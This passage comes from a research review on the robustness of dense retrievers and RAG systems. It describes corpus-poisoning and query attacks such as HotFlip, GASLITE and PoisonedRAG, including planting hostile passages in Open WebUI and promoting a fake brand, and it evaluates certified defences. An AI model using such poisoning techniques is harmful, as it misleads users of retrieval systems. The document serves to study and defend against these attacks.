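The success rate also depends on how many passages the attacker adds, which a typo test does not account for. When the number dropped from 50 to 10, the rate fell from 89.3% to 49.0% for Contriever on MS MARCO and from 55.0% to 22.7% for BGE-M3 on HotpotQA.

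Ordinary perturbations can lower scores more on question sets where attacks succeed less often. For each of the seven retrievers on which the attack succeeded at least once with 50 passages, the success rate was lowest on MS MARCO. But misspellings lowered Contriever's score by about 42% there and only 24% on NQ. Paraphrasing lowered scores by 13% to 20% on MS MARCO and by about 3% on HotpotQA, where the attack did much more damage to most of the models.

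Query length may explain part of this reversal. MS MARCO queries average six words and HotpotQA queries average 17.6, so changing one word alters a larger share of an MS MARCO query. The extra words in HotpotQA queries don't protect against a planted passage in the same way, because poisoning leaves the query unchanged.

The two scores also measure different kinds of harm. A planted passage ranked 20th counts as a successful attack even though nDCG@10 hasn't changed. No formula can therefore convert a 42% drop into a success rate, and neither number can be read as the worst case of the other.

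### Retrievers whose vectors point the same way

The researchers looked for a property of the retrievers that might explain both kinds of weakness. Their best candidate was the average cosine similarity across 100,000 random pairs of passages. A high average means that even unrelated passages have vectors pointing in similar directions.

On MS MARCO, this average had a correlation of 0.91 with the misspelling drop, 0.97 with the synonym drop and 0.91 with attack success. The calculation left out Contriever, whose long passage vectors would have distorted it. Two quantities that each have a correlation of 0.91 with a third must also be correlated with each other, by at least

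$$0.91^2-(1-0.91^2)\approx0.66$$

On MS MARCO, then, the misspelling test would still rank retrievers somewhat like the attack does even without Contriever.

With only seven retrievers, however, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.91 runs from about 0.50 to 0.99. The attack success rates on MS MARCO also fall into two clusters. With 50 passages, the rate is below 1% for four retrievers and between 6% and 10% for the other three, so the correlation may mostly reflect a single difference between two groups. The researchers calculated 36 correlations for this average and a related measure of how evenly a retriever uses its dimensions, and about two of these would pass the 5% significance threshold by chance.

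The link with misspellings recurred, with correlations of 0.92 on NQ and 0.75 on HotpotQA, although the second is borderline. The link with poisoning was not significant on either dataset, and the evenness measure did not reliably predict attack success. The researchers also tried the spectral norm, which measures how much a model's layers can amplify a change to their input, and found no significant correlations with any of the tests.

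*GASLITEing the Retrieval* provides some independent support for a link between embedding geometry and vulnerability to attack. It found that E5, a retriever that gives high similarities to random pairs of texts, was consistently easier to poison than MiniLM, which doesn't. The paper suggests that an attacker needs more passages to cover queries that are spread over a wider range of directions, but it leaves open whether the geometry causes the vulnerability.

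The April 2026 study tested for a causal effect by changing the geometry directly. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest Qwen3 model on MS MARCO with a penalty for high similarity between passages. On FiQA, the average similarity fell from 0.801 to 0.139 while nDCG@10 stayed at 35.5 out of 100. But overall, the model became no more stable under the five query variations. The experiment did not include poisoning, so it doesn't show whether the same change would make an attack harder.

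A simple calculation shows how the average similarity can change without affecting a ranking. If a retriever uses dot products, adding the same vector $c$ to every passage vector gives

$$E_Q(q)^\top\big(E_P(p)+c\big)=E_Q(q)^\top E_P(p)+E_Q(q)^\top c$$

The last term is the same for every passage, so it doesn't change their order, however similar the passages now look to one another. This isn't exact for cosine similarity, which Qwen3 uses, but the penalty may still have removed a shared component that had little to do with the ranking.

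### Larger models in the same family

Differences in training can hide the effect of size when the retrievers come from different families. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were generally less sensitive to ordinary perturbations and less vulnerable to attack. From the 0.6-billion-parameter model to the 8-billion-parameter one, the misspelling drop on NQ fell from 17.4% to 10.1%, and attack success on HotpotQA with 50 passages fell from 25.1% to 11.0%, although the 4-billion-parameter model was slightly harder to poison on NQ than the largest. Size helped less with reordered and paraphrased queries.

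Liu et al. (2025), in *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval*, fine-tuned 19 BERT models spanning a wider range of sizes. They compared performance on unfamiliar datasets with performance under an attack that replaces important words in a document with synonyms to raise its rank. Performance on unfamiliar data improved smoothly with size and closely fitted a simple formula. Performance under attack followed the same general trend but fluctuated too much for the formula to fit, and became predictable only after the models had trained on examples of the attack. The ordinary test here was a change of dataset rather than a perturbation, but it also indicated the direction of the trend without giving the level for a particular model.

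### Ordinary queries, optimised documents

The April 2026 study varies the query in one test and the document collection in the other. It can't show how much optimisation adds because it never compares random and optimised changes to the same input. To measure that, a study could compare random query edits with optimised ones, as Wang and Yu did with suffixes for a single BERT model, or ordinary added passages with poisoned ones.

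Contriever may do badly on the two tests for unrelated reasons. Its sensitivity to poisoning comes largely from the length of the planted passages' vectors. In an experiment on a collection of arguments, *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* found that passages optimised against the original Contriever had an average vector length of 8.51, compared with 1.69 for normal passages. For Dragon+, which resisted the attack much better, the averages were 70.87 and 65.65. A misspelling doesn't change the length of any passage vector. If the two weaknesses are unrelated, another retriever could do badly on only one of the tests.

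Contriever performed very differently in an ordinary test on the document side. In *Robustness Risk of Conversational Retrieval*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) added harmless chat phrases such as "How can I assist you today?" to collections of saved conversations, without optimising the phrases or matching them to the queries. When these phrases made up 5% of the documents, the nDCG@5 of a Qwen3 retriever with 4 billion parameters fell from 0.362 to 0.223, and the highest-ranked phrase was, on average, between first and second place. Contriever and E5 were largely unaffected.

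Qwen3 was thus fragile and Contriever stable, the opposite of the poisoning results. However, Qwen3 failed when it received the query alone, and a short instruction in front of the query largely fixed the problem. The poisoning study used the developers' default instructions, so its low attack success rates for Qwen3 apply to the protected set-up. Chen and colleagues also added far more text than the poisoning study, whose 50 passages are only about 0.002% of the NQ collection.

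### Attacks that work on only one retriever

The poisoning results so far assume that the attacker has the retriever's weights. The researchers also added the 50 passages optimised against each retriever to the collections searched by the other seven. The success rate stayed below 1% for every pair of retrievers on all three question sets. Even Contriever, which was easy to attack directly, almost never ranked passages optimised against another retriever in its top 20.

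A typo, by contrast, needs no access to the model and can harm any of these retrievers. If an operator keeps the model's identity and weights secret, misspellings may therefore be a more common source of failure than attacks. But the transfer test covers only the simplest black-box attack. The study did not try attacks built on an imitation of the target, because good imitations of such large models are expensive to train. Other researchers have built attacks that use stand-in language models to choose the inserted text and need neither the target's weights nor its users' queries.

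The lack of transfer also means that a benchmark can't avoid optimising harmful passages for each retriever by publishing a fixed set, as AdvGLUE did with harmful sentences. Passages optimised against Linq would make BGE-M3 look almost perfectly safe on HotpotQA, where a direct attack on it succeeded for 55% of queries.

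## Does a changed retrieval result change the final answer?

The poisoning tests on eight retrievers counted an attack as successful once a planted passage reached the top 20, before any language model processed it. But the passage harms users only if it changes the answer. It may not, because the model may have learned the answer in training, find it in another retrieved passage, or ignore the planted one. The model can also answer wrongly even when the right passage is retrieved.

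### From lost passages to lost answers

Let $R$ be the share of questions for which the right passage reaches the language model. Accuracy is $a_1$ on those questions and $a_0$ on the rest, so overall accuracy is

$$A=R\,a_1+(1-R)\,a_0$$

If a perturbation changes only $R$, then $\Delta A=\Delta R\,(a_1-a_0)$. With $a_1=90\%$ and $a_0=40\%$, a 30-point loss of recall costs 15 points of accuracy.

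In Lewis and colleagues' 2020 system, $a_0$ was 11.8% on Natural Questions. *Sufficient Context* (2024) found that later models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was not enough to answer them, mostly because the models had learned the answers in training. The same loss of recall therefore reduces accuracy less for a model that can answer more questions without retrieval.

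Accuracy can also fall while retrieval improves. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) varied the number of retrieved passages for 500 SQuAD questions. With five passages instead of two, the system found text from the right source for 83.4% of questions, up from 72.6%. But exact-match accuracy, which requires the same words as the reference answer, fell from 45.5% to 36.7%. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old, and Muthyam cut its input off at 512 tokens. The question came after the passages, so the cutoff may have removed it from the longest prompts.

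### DeRAG's answer test

Wang and Yu, whose optimised suffixes moved irrelevant documents up the ranking, also tested the effect on answers. They had a language model answer 500 questions each from SQuAD and NQ-Open using the original top ten passages. They then used a gradient-free search to look for a five-token suffix that would bring an unrelated passage into the top ten and, if that worked, into first place. The table shows exact-match accuracy, with each group's share of the questions in brackets.

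| Questions | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| All, before the attack | 0.322 | 0.782 |
| All, after the attack | 0.236 | 0.666 |
| Unrelated passage ranked first | 0.053 (11.4%) | 0.619 (8.4%) |
| In the top ten but not first | 0.162 (42.0%) | 0.670 (91.4%) |
| Not in the top ten | 0.348 (46.6%) | 1.000 (0.2%) |

On NQ-Open, the unrelated passage reached the top ten results for 99.8% of questions, but accuracy fell by only 11.6 points. Using the retrieval success rate to estimate the loss in accuracy would overstate it more than eightfold.

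The 0.053 on SQuAD is 3 correct answers out of 57. Wang and Yu grouped the questions by the outcome of the attack, which may also have sorted them by difficulty, and they give no separate baseline for each group. The questions on which the attack failed scored 0.348, higher than the 0.322 for the whole set before the attack, which suggests some sorting. If the suffix changed nothing for those questions, the other 267 fell from 0.30 to 0.14. Sorting would then explain little of their combined loss, but the 57 could still have been unusually hard. The overall fall from 0.322 to 0.236 avoids this problem because it compares the same 500 questions.

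An unrelated passage takes up only one of ten places and contains no rival answer, so it probably isn't the main cause of the damage. The suffix may also have pushed the right passage out of the top ten, or confused the language model directly if the model read it. Wang and Yu's description of the test doesn't establish the cause.

### Ordinary search results

Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, found much less to worry about. They gave 11 language models 1,500 questions from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and ASQA, with 5 to 100 Wikipedia passages found by BM25 or a BGE dense retriever. The passages came in their original order, reversed or shuffled. The study uses three measures:

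- The no-degradation rate is the share of cases in which the answer with passages is at least as good as the same model's answer without any.
- Retrieval size robustness is the share of cases in which a larger number of passages does at least as well as every smaller number tested.
- Retrieval order robustness is one minus twice the standard deviation of a question's scores across the three orders, averaged over all cases.

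Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%. Most models also became more accurate as the number of passages grew, unlike Muthyam's.

These percentages can make a model look more robust than it is. Retrieval can't make a wrong answer worse, so every question that a model gets wrong from memory counts as "no degradation". A model that knows 40% of the answers and loses a quarter of them when it reads the passages still scores 90%. Larger models can score lower because they know more answers that they could lose, and Llama 3.1 8B scored as more robust than the 70B version. Mistral Large did worse with retrieval than without it, losing answers it had known on about 14% of the questions.

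Order robustness can hide similar trade-offs. If answers are graded as right or wrong, a score of 90% means that passage order changed the result in about one case in ten. Showing the models their own no-retrieval answers as drafts made them more robust, but it may have limited the best accuracy they could reach.

The results don't contradict Wang and Yu's. Cao and colleagues left the questions unchanged and excluded planted falsehoods, so they measured only how models use a normal mix of helpful and unhelpful passages.

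### Passages that mislead

Relevant-looking passages can do more harm than random ones. Park and Lee (2024), in *Toward Robust RALMs*, took questions that a model answered correctly from five passages, added one more passage and counted how many answers stayed correct. The most harmful additions described a similar fact, such as the first Fields Medal when the question was about the first Nobel Prize in physics. Gemma, a 7-billion-parameter model, kept 83.8% of its correct answers on Natural Questions. On that dataset, the retriever's sixth-ranked passage did more harm than a random one for five of seven models.

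Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, corrupted the documents themselves. They turned 14,042 MMLU questions into short reference articles containing the right answer, then had a language model write twelve corrupted versions of each, covering four types of corruption at three severities. "Wrong answer" articles name a wrong option as correct, and "contradiction" articles assert a wrong answer that clashes with what the tested model may have learned. The other two types introduce a numerical typo or replace content with filler.

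Five models then answered 700 of the questions using the top five passages. In most conditions, a filter hid every document except those with one type and severity of corruption. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over severities.

| Model | No documents | Clean | Wrong answer | Contradiction | Typo | Filler | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 51.0 | 92.2 | 98.2 | 82.4 |
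| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 89.2 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 65.0 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 42.1 | 92.5 | 99.0 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 31.7 | 88.6 | 94.0 | 74.7 |

The retriever stays the same, and the filter means that corrupted passages don't have to outrank clean ones, so the damage comes from what the passages say. Every model did worse with wrong-answer articles than with no documents. Scores with clean documents hid large differences between models. Qwen3 beat Opus by 4.5 points without documents but trailed it by 45 points with wrong-answer articles.

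Many of the filler articles must still have revealed the answer. Llama's accuracy was 94.0% with the filler and 42.3% without documents, and the two figures should have been close if it had discarded the filler. The paper's suggestion that models find off-topic content easier to discard therefore doesn't explain the filler results.

In the unfiltered mixed condition, about 79% of the retrieved passages were corrupted. Accuracy stayed fairly high because clean passages could also appear and two of the four corruption types did little harm. Yang and colleagues therefore warn against treating the mixed score as a worst case. More severe corruption didn't always reduce accuracy more. Moderate contradictions cut Sonnet's accuracy to 41.1%, compared with about 56% for both subtle and obvious ones. A language model produced the severity levels and no human validated them, so the wording of the generated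 articles may explain this pattern.

### Tampering after the search

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) isolated the language model completely by editing passages after retrieval. It used simple rules to swap names, change numbers or insert a "not" in up to three passages, which a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B then read. The table's first results column shows the share of previously correct answers that became incorrect. The other two show shares of all answers, and they overlap because the model sometimes repeated a false detail and then declined to answer.

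| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | False detail repeated | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

Much of the loss came from refusals. The prompt restricted the model to answering from the passages, and when it received three true but irrelevant passages, it declined every time. With no passages and an instruction to use its own knowledge, it answered 83.7% of questions correctly. In the formula above, $a_0$ therefore depends on the instructions as well as the model's knowledge.

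The rows also cover different mixes of questions, because a rule can alter only passages that contain something it applies to. With no passages altered, the model declined 31.3% of the time, but in a separate clean test covering all the questions it declined 12.2%. The sample has 37 distinct questions, and the 95% interval for three altered passages is 51.5% to 92.0%. Fasolino withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the study after finding that its "clean" baseline contained one corrupted passage.

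### Being retrieved and being believed

An attacker who plants a passage in the collection needs it both to reach the top k and to change the answer. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, designed their attack around these two conditions. Each planted passage has one part that resembles the question and another, written by a language model, that supports a chosen wrong answer. They added five passages for each of 100 questions to a collection of 2.7 million and gave the top five results to PaLM 2. The comparison on Natural Questions includes attacks that meet only one of the conditions:

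| Planted text | Share of the top five | Chosen wrong answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question repeated | 100% | 3% |
| Optimised gibberish (Zhong and colleagues' method) | 99% | 1% |
| False statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG, with gradients | 100% | 97% |

The corpus-poisoning attack that did well in retrieval tests almost never produced the attacker's chosen answer. It may still do harm, because filling all five retrieved passages with gibberish leaves no room for the right one, and this comparison doesn't count refusals or other wrong answers. Using gradients to optimize PoisonedRAG's passages made them slightly easier to retrieve but didn't change how often the attack succeeded.

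PoisonedRAG also filled nearly every place in the top five, so the model rarely received a correct passage. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when correct passages are plentiful. Its benchmark, RAG Security Bench, covers 13 attacks. Seven are designed to produce a chosen wrong answer, and six are designed to make the system refuse to answer. The default system uses Contriever to retrieve five passages and gives them to GPT-4o-mini.

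The next table compares black-box PoisonedRAG with CorruptRAG-AK, an attack designed to maximise the effect of each planted passage. Retrieval F1 rises as more planted passages reach the top five.

| Natural Questions collection | PoisonedRAG: retrieval F1 | PoisonedRAG: attack success | CorruptRAG-AK: retrieval F1 | CorruptRAG-AK: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 62% | 0.95 | 88% |
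| More correct passages | 0.48 | 11% | 0.40 | 50% |
| Many more correct passages | 0.19 | 3% | 0.17 | 20% |

The extra passages displaced the planted ones and gave the model better evidence. In the middle row, PoisonedRAG's retrieval score halved, but its success rate fell by more than four-fifths. CorruptRAG-AK succeeded over four times as often as PoisonedRAG in that row despite a slightly lower retrieval score, so its advantage comes from the content of its passages. Another attack, AgentPoison, succeeded 99% of the time on Natural Questions but never caused a refusal on BoolQ's yes/no questions, despite a perfect retrieval score there.

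PoisonedRAG's 62% success rate on the original collection is well below the 97% reported in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to different language model settings. *ToxicRAG* (2026) also found that the attack whose passages are retrieved most often doesn't always change the most answers. PoisonedRAG's passages often ranked higher than ToxicRAG's, but changed fewer answers in most of the paper's single-run tests.

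An attack success rate based on answers can still be misleading. Zou and colleagues counted a success whenever the chosen wrong answer appeared in the output, so "Paris, not Madrid" would count as a success for "Madrid". Their manual checks gave similar rates overall. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, however, Dahal and Xiong (2026) used a language model to judge whether an answer endorsed the false claim or only mentioned it, and found that the choice of criterion can change which defence ranks best. They also compared the same questions with and without each defence, and found that defences can introduce the attacker's answer where it hadn't appeared before.

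### Which tests cover the whole chain?

According to the survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026), benchmarks usually score retrieval with measures such as recall, and answers with accuracy, F1 or attack success rate. A test covers the whole chain from retrieval to answer only if it runs the retriever on the altered query or collection and scores the final answer.

| Test | What changes | Change goes through the retriever? | Answer scored? |
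|---|---|---|---|
| Perçin and colleagues, QE-RAG, Jang and colleagues | Query | Yes | Yes |
| Wang and Yu, answer test | Query | Yes | Yes |
| PoisonedRAG, RAG Security Bench | Collection | Yes | Yes |
| RAGSTRESS | Documents | Partly: the filter removes clean competitors, except in the mixed condition | Yes |
| Cao and colleagues | Number and order of passages | No | Yes |
| Fasolino | Passages after retrieval | No | Yes |
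| Zeng and colleagues, RARE, altered queries | Query | No | Yes |
| April 2026 study of eight retrievers | Query or collection | Yes | No |

PoisonedRAG and RAG Security Bench report both retrieval and answer scores, so the comparison with CorruptRAG-AK could separate effects on retrieval from effects on the answer. For their answer test, Wang and Yu report where the unrelated passage ranked, but not whether the correct one was still in the top ten.

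## What would a benchmark have to report to bound the worst case?

RAG Security Bench and PoisonedRAG follow an attack from the document collection to the final answer, but they only measure the attacks that researchers tried. Each successful attack proves that a failure exists. Stronger attacks might succeed where these failed, so accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, which may be much lower.

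The attack success rates in *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (April 2026), the study of eight retrievers, are a lower bound on the possible damage. The paper describes its white-box HotFlip attack as "the worst-case upper bound on attack effectiveness", and an attacker with less access and the same search method should indeed do no better. But an attacker with the same access and a better search method might.

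### A stronger search

Ben-Tov and Sharif tested how much a better search matters in *GASLITEing the Retrieval*, which they presented at the security conference CCS in 2025. Their attack, GASLITE, adds passages that start with a fixed message and end with 100 optimised tokens. It changes HotFlip's search in three ways:

- It averages the gradient over 50 versions of the text, each with one random token changed. This gives a better estimate of what replacing a whole token would do.
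- It uses each averaged gradient for up to 20 swaps at different positions instead of one.
- It rejects candidates whose tokens would change when a program converts them to text and back.

In a test on one retriever and one topic, GASLITE's success rate was 84.6%. It fell to 71.2% without the averaging, 74.4% without the token check, and 80.7% with one swap at a time.

The main experiments covered nine retrievers and the 8.8 million passages of MS MARCO. In the easiest setting, the attacker knows the exact question and adds one passage. The table shows the percentage of cases in which that passage reached the top ten. The simplest attack pastes the question after the attacker's message.

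| Retriever | Question pasted in | HotFlip, as used by Zhong and colleagues | GASLITE |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 58.8 | 35.3 | 100 |
| MiniLM | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| GTR-T5 | 56.9 | 27.5 | 100 |
| MPNet (cosine) | 33.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Arctic | 90.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Contriever | 96.1 | 49.0 | 100 |
| Contriever-ms | 58.8 | 72.5 | 100 |
| ANCE | 30.6 | 100 | 100 |
| MPNet (dot product) | 45.1 | 98.0 | 100 |

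A benchmark that used only HotFlip would have rated GTR-T5 as far safer than MiniLM. But GASLITE's passage ranked first for every question on both models, and on the other seven retrievers. HotFlip's results therefore mostly measure how well its search worked on each model. Ben-Tov and Sharif attribute HotFlip's failures mainly to tokens that changed during the conversion to text. With about 50 questions per retriever, a result of 100% is compatible with a true rate as low as 94%, but that hardly affects the comparison.

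The attack gets harder as the attacker knows less about the questions:

| What the attacker knows | Passages added | How often one reached the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question | 1 | 100% on all nine retrievers |
| The topic, plus half of the questions about it | 10 | Over 50% of the other questions, on average, for six of nine retrievers |
| 25,000 questions on all subjects | 100 | 5% to 20% of new questions for most retrievers |

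The topic test used eight subjects, including vaccines, mortgages and Harry Potter. On every retriever, GASLITE did at least 1.4 times as well as either of the other attacks. In the hardest setting, HotFlip stayed below 6%. A retriever therefore has no single level of vulnerability, even for the same attack and collection.

Ben-Tov and Sharif also estimated how well a perfect search would do by placing a vector exactly at the average of each group of target query vectors, without finding text that would produce it. In the topic test, GASLITE achieved most of this ideal attack's success on every retriever, which suggests that its search rarely gets stuck.

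The ideal attack isn't an upper bound either. Suppose two target queries point in directions 90° apart, and a passage needs a similarity of 0.8 to reach the top ten. The average direction is 45° from each query, which gives a similarity of 0.71, so the "ideal" passage misses the top ten for both queries, while a passage pointing straight at one query would reach it for that query. Ben-Tov and Sharif prove that finding the best set of passages is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case efficiently.

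### Did the resistant models really resist?

GTE's 0% in the study of eight retrievers is the result that most needs rechecking, but GASLITE's tests didn't include that model. They included GTE-ModernBERT, a different model from the same family, which was about as vulnerable as the average retriever in the topic test.

Two models that resisted HotFlip fairly well in other experiments were also tested against GASLITE. Using 50 passages each time, HotFlip succeeded on 25.1% of HotpotQA queries with the smallest Qwen3 retriever, and on 11.6% of MS MARCO queries with ANCE in Zhong and colleagues' study. GASLITE reached the top ten for every known question on both models. These results aren't directly comparable, because HotFlip had to work on unseen questions about any subject. HotFlip also scored 100% on ANCE when it had the question in advance, so the easier goal is enough to explain the difference.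 It is not known whether a stronger search would raise HotFlip's low success rates on unseen questions.

### Short searches and misleading gradients

The researchers behind *RAGPart & RAGMask* ran HotFlip for 30 steps with 30 candidates per step, and it succeeded on only 18% of Natural Questions queries with the retriever multilingual E5. They explain that they had limited the search to save computation. On a smaller set of queries, they then let it run for longer:

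| Steps | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 16% | 50% | 50% | 78% | 82% | 88% | 88% | 90% |

The same retriever looks robust at the left of this table and vulnerable at the right. The rate stayed at 50% between 40 and 50 steps before rising again, so a short plateau does not prove that the search has finished.

In the main results, pasting the question into the document worked for 73% of the queries, four times the rate of the white-box attack, which had full access to the model. When a method that needs no access beats a white-box search, the search is probably too weak. The GASLITE experiments had the same result with Contriever, where pasting in the question scored 96.1% and HotFlip scored 49.0%.

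Researchers working on image classifiers ran into this problem some years earlier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from a 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially. For example, a defence might round every pixel value before classifying the image. A tiny change disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and gives an attacker no direction to search in. A slightly larger change can still cause an error, but a search that relies on the gradient will miss it.

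This is also a reason for caution about RAGPart, one of the two defences in *RAGPart & RAGMask*. RAGPart splits each document into fragments and averages their vectors in different combinations. HotFlip succeeded on at most 2% of queries against it, even after 100 steps. But HotFlip had optimised its text against the undefended retriever, so this result doesn't show how often an attack designed for the defended system would succeed.

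### Proof by majority vote

Certified robustness means proving that no passage can do harm, within stated limits, rather than searching for a harmful one. RobustRAG, an earlier defence that *RAGPart & RAGMask* discusses, has the language model answer from each retrieved passage separately and then combines the answers.

The simplest way to combine them is a majority vote. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for the question about the Harwick ferry. Seven lead to the answer "1890", two lead to "1912" and one gives no answer. A corrupted passage can affect only its own vote. At worst, it takes a vote from "1890" and gives it to "1912". With $c$ corrupted passages, "1890" still wins if

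$$7-c>2+c$$

This holds for two corrupted passages, which leave a vote of five to four, but not for three. The proof doesn't depend on what the corrupted passages contain or how the attacker found them. It would fail if the model read all ten passages together, because one passage could then influence how the model uses the others.

A benchmark can turn this into a score. In general, the right answer is safe if its lead over the strongest wrong answer is more than $2c$ votes. Here are five invented questions:

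| Question | Votes for the right answer | Votes for the strongest wrong answer | Corrupted passages it can withstand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 6 | Already wrong |

Ordinary accuracy is 80%. Certified accuracy is 40% against one or two corrupted passages, 20% against three and zero against four. If the strongest known attack with one passage leaves accuracy at 60%, the worst case lies between the two results:

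$$\underbrace{40\%}_{\text{certified}}\ \le\ \text{worst-case accuracy}\ \le\ \underbrace{60\%}_{\text{under attack}}$$

A stronger attack can lower the upper figure, and a better proof can raise the lower one. Both figures must describe the same system, questions and perturbation set.

Isolation requires the model to run ten times for each question. Each useful passage must also contain enough to answer the question alone, so questions that combine facts from two passages are a problem. The guarantee covers only a limited number of corrupted passages in the top ten, so it doesn't hold against an attacker who fills most of those places, as PoisonedRAG did with its five planted passages.

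Other guarantees, such as RAGPart's robustness condition, rest on assumptions about the attack. If a document has five fragments and two are poisoned, nine of the ten possible groups of three contain at least one poisoned fragment, but only three contain both. The proof requires fewer than half of the groups to be harmful, so it assumes that a single poisoned fragment does no damage when averaged with two clean ones. This assumption fits Contriever poorly, because its vectors for poisoned passages can be unusually long, and one long vector can dominate an average.

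### What PRA-RAG guarantees

In *PRA-RAG*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to get a guarantee without running the language model once per passage. Their system retrieves eight passages and forms all 56 possible groups of three. It represents each group as a vector and looks for the group at the centre of the smallest ball that contains more than half of the 56, because a few corrupted passages should have little influence on where most of the groups lie. The language model then receives a weighted average of the embeddings in the chosen group.

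The proof starts with a ball centred on the chosen group and wide enough to hold 50 of the 56 groups. One corrupted passage belongs to 21 groups, so at least 29 unaffected groups remain inside, which is still a majority. After the attack, the system chooses a new centre whose ball also holds a majority. Two majorities must share at least one group, so the old and new centres can't be further apart than the two radii combined. With the approximation that Tan and colleagues use, the limit is three times the radius of the first ball.

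This works only if the clean groups outnumber the rest. For $K$ retrieved passages, groups of $n$ and $\varepsilon$ corrupted passages, the condition is

$$\binom{K-\varepsilon}{n}>\frac12\binom{K}{n}$$

In the default set-up, the guarantee covers one corrupted passage, which leaves 35 of the 56 groups clean, but not two, which leave only 20. It also doesn't cover some of the paper's experiments. With 20 passages, four of them poisoned, and groups of three, 560 of the 1,140 groups are clean, just under half. The low attack success rates in those experiments are therefore test results without certification.

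The guarantee also limits how far a vector can turn, but it does not rule out a different answer. Across the main experiments, the average limit under attack ranged from 0.84 to 2.34 radians, or about 48 to 134 degrees. At 90 degrees, two vectors have a similarity of zero, so the answer could easily change without breaking the guarantee. Tan and colleagues must also assume that groups with a poisoned passage lie clearly apart from most clean ones to conclude that the system picks a clean group. They state this assumption in an appendix, although the main text describes the method as working without strict separation.

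In tests, the method did well at blocking the attacker's answer. The table shows percentage results for Mistral-7B when one of eight retrieved passages came from PoisonedRAG.

| Questions and system | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attacked | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, ordinary RAG | 61 | 26 | 46 |
| Natural Questions, RobustRAG | 67 | 66 | 9 |
| Natural Questions, PRA-RAG | 60 | 62 | 1 |
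| HotpotQA, ordinary RAG | 55 | 17 | 48 |
| HotpotQA, RobustRAG | 57 | 56 | 24 |
| HotpotQA, PRA-RAG | 49 | 37 | 3 |

PRA-RAG gave the attacker's answer least often, but RobustRAG was more accurate under attack, by 19 points on HotpotQA. Which method is better depends on whether a planted answer is worse than other mistakes.

PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per Natural Questions query, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. Its time rises quickly with the number of passages, reaching 68 seconds for 16. Tan and colleagues reduce this to about 11 seconds by sampling 200 groups at random, with little change in accuracy. However, the limit on damage is then no longer guaranteed, because their proof shows that the sampled radius is probably no larger than the true one, so the limit may be too small. In their experiments, the limits with and without sampling usually differed by less than 3%.

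Neither the majority vote nor PRA-RAG covers altered queries. Both assume that only a few of the passages retrieved for a query change, but a typo in the query can replace all of them. Testing every variant of a query still gives an exact worst case, but this is practical only if the perturbation set is small.

### Is the worst case worth measuring?

There are good reasons to doubt that worst-case scores matter in practice. Attackers often lack access to the retriever's weights, and passages optimised for one of the eight retrievers in the April 2026 study almost never worked on another. Those passages were also strings of word fragments in several languages, which no reader would take for a normal document. Users also have little reason to sabotage their own questions.

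Many systems use retrievers that anyone can download, which weakens the objection about access. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted seven open models among the ten best on a public leaderboard in 2025. They also tried GASLITE on Open WebUI, a chat program that uses MiniLM by default. They took ten passages from their Harry Potter test, each carrying a message hostile to the character, and inserted them unchanged into the text of the first book. The program then split the books into chunks by its own rules. At least one planted passage reached the language model for 13 of 20 questions, and seven answers turned negative. The unoptimised message reached the model once and turned no answers negative. The attack clearly still worked in a real program, although with only 20 questions, the 95% interval for the share of answers that turned negative runs from 15% to 59%.

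Many systems also search collections that outsiders can edit, such as Wikipedia, Reddit or the open web, and some outsiders have an obvious motive to manipulate the results. In another test, GASLITE used ten passages in a collection of more than eight million to get an invented phone brand into the top ten results for 76% of new questions about buying a phone, whereas ten copies of the plain advertisement never reached the top ten.

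Attacks can work without strange text or access to the target's weights. *RAGPart & RAGMask* includes an attack in which a language model rewrites an irrelevant document in readable prose to match a question. The researchers built it using only Contriever, where it succeeded on 91% of Natural Questions queries, but it also worked on 79% with ANCE, 81% with multilingual E5 and 70% with GTE Large. Optimised fragments, by contrast, have near-zero transfer. The rewritten documents incorporate parts of the question, so ranking them highly is partly correct behaviour for a retriever. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* lists several more black-box attacks that produce natural-looking documents, and Wang and Yu's gradient-free search needs only similarity scores.

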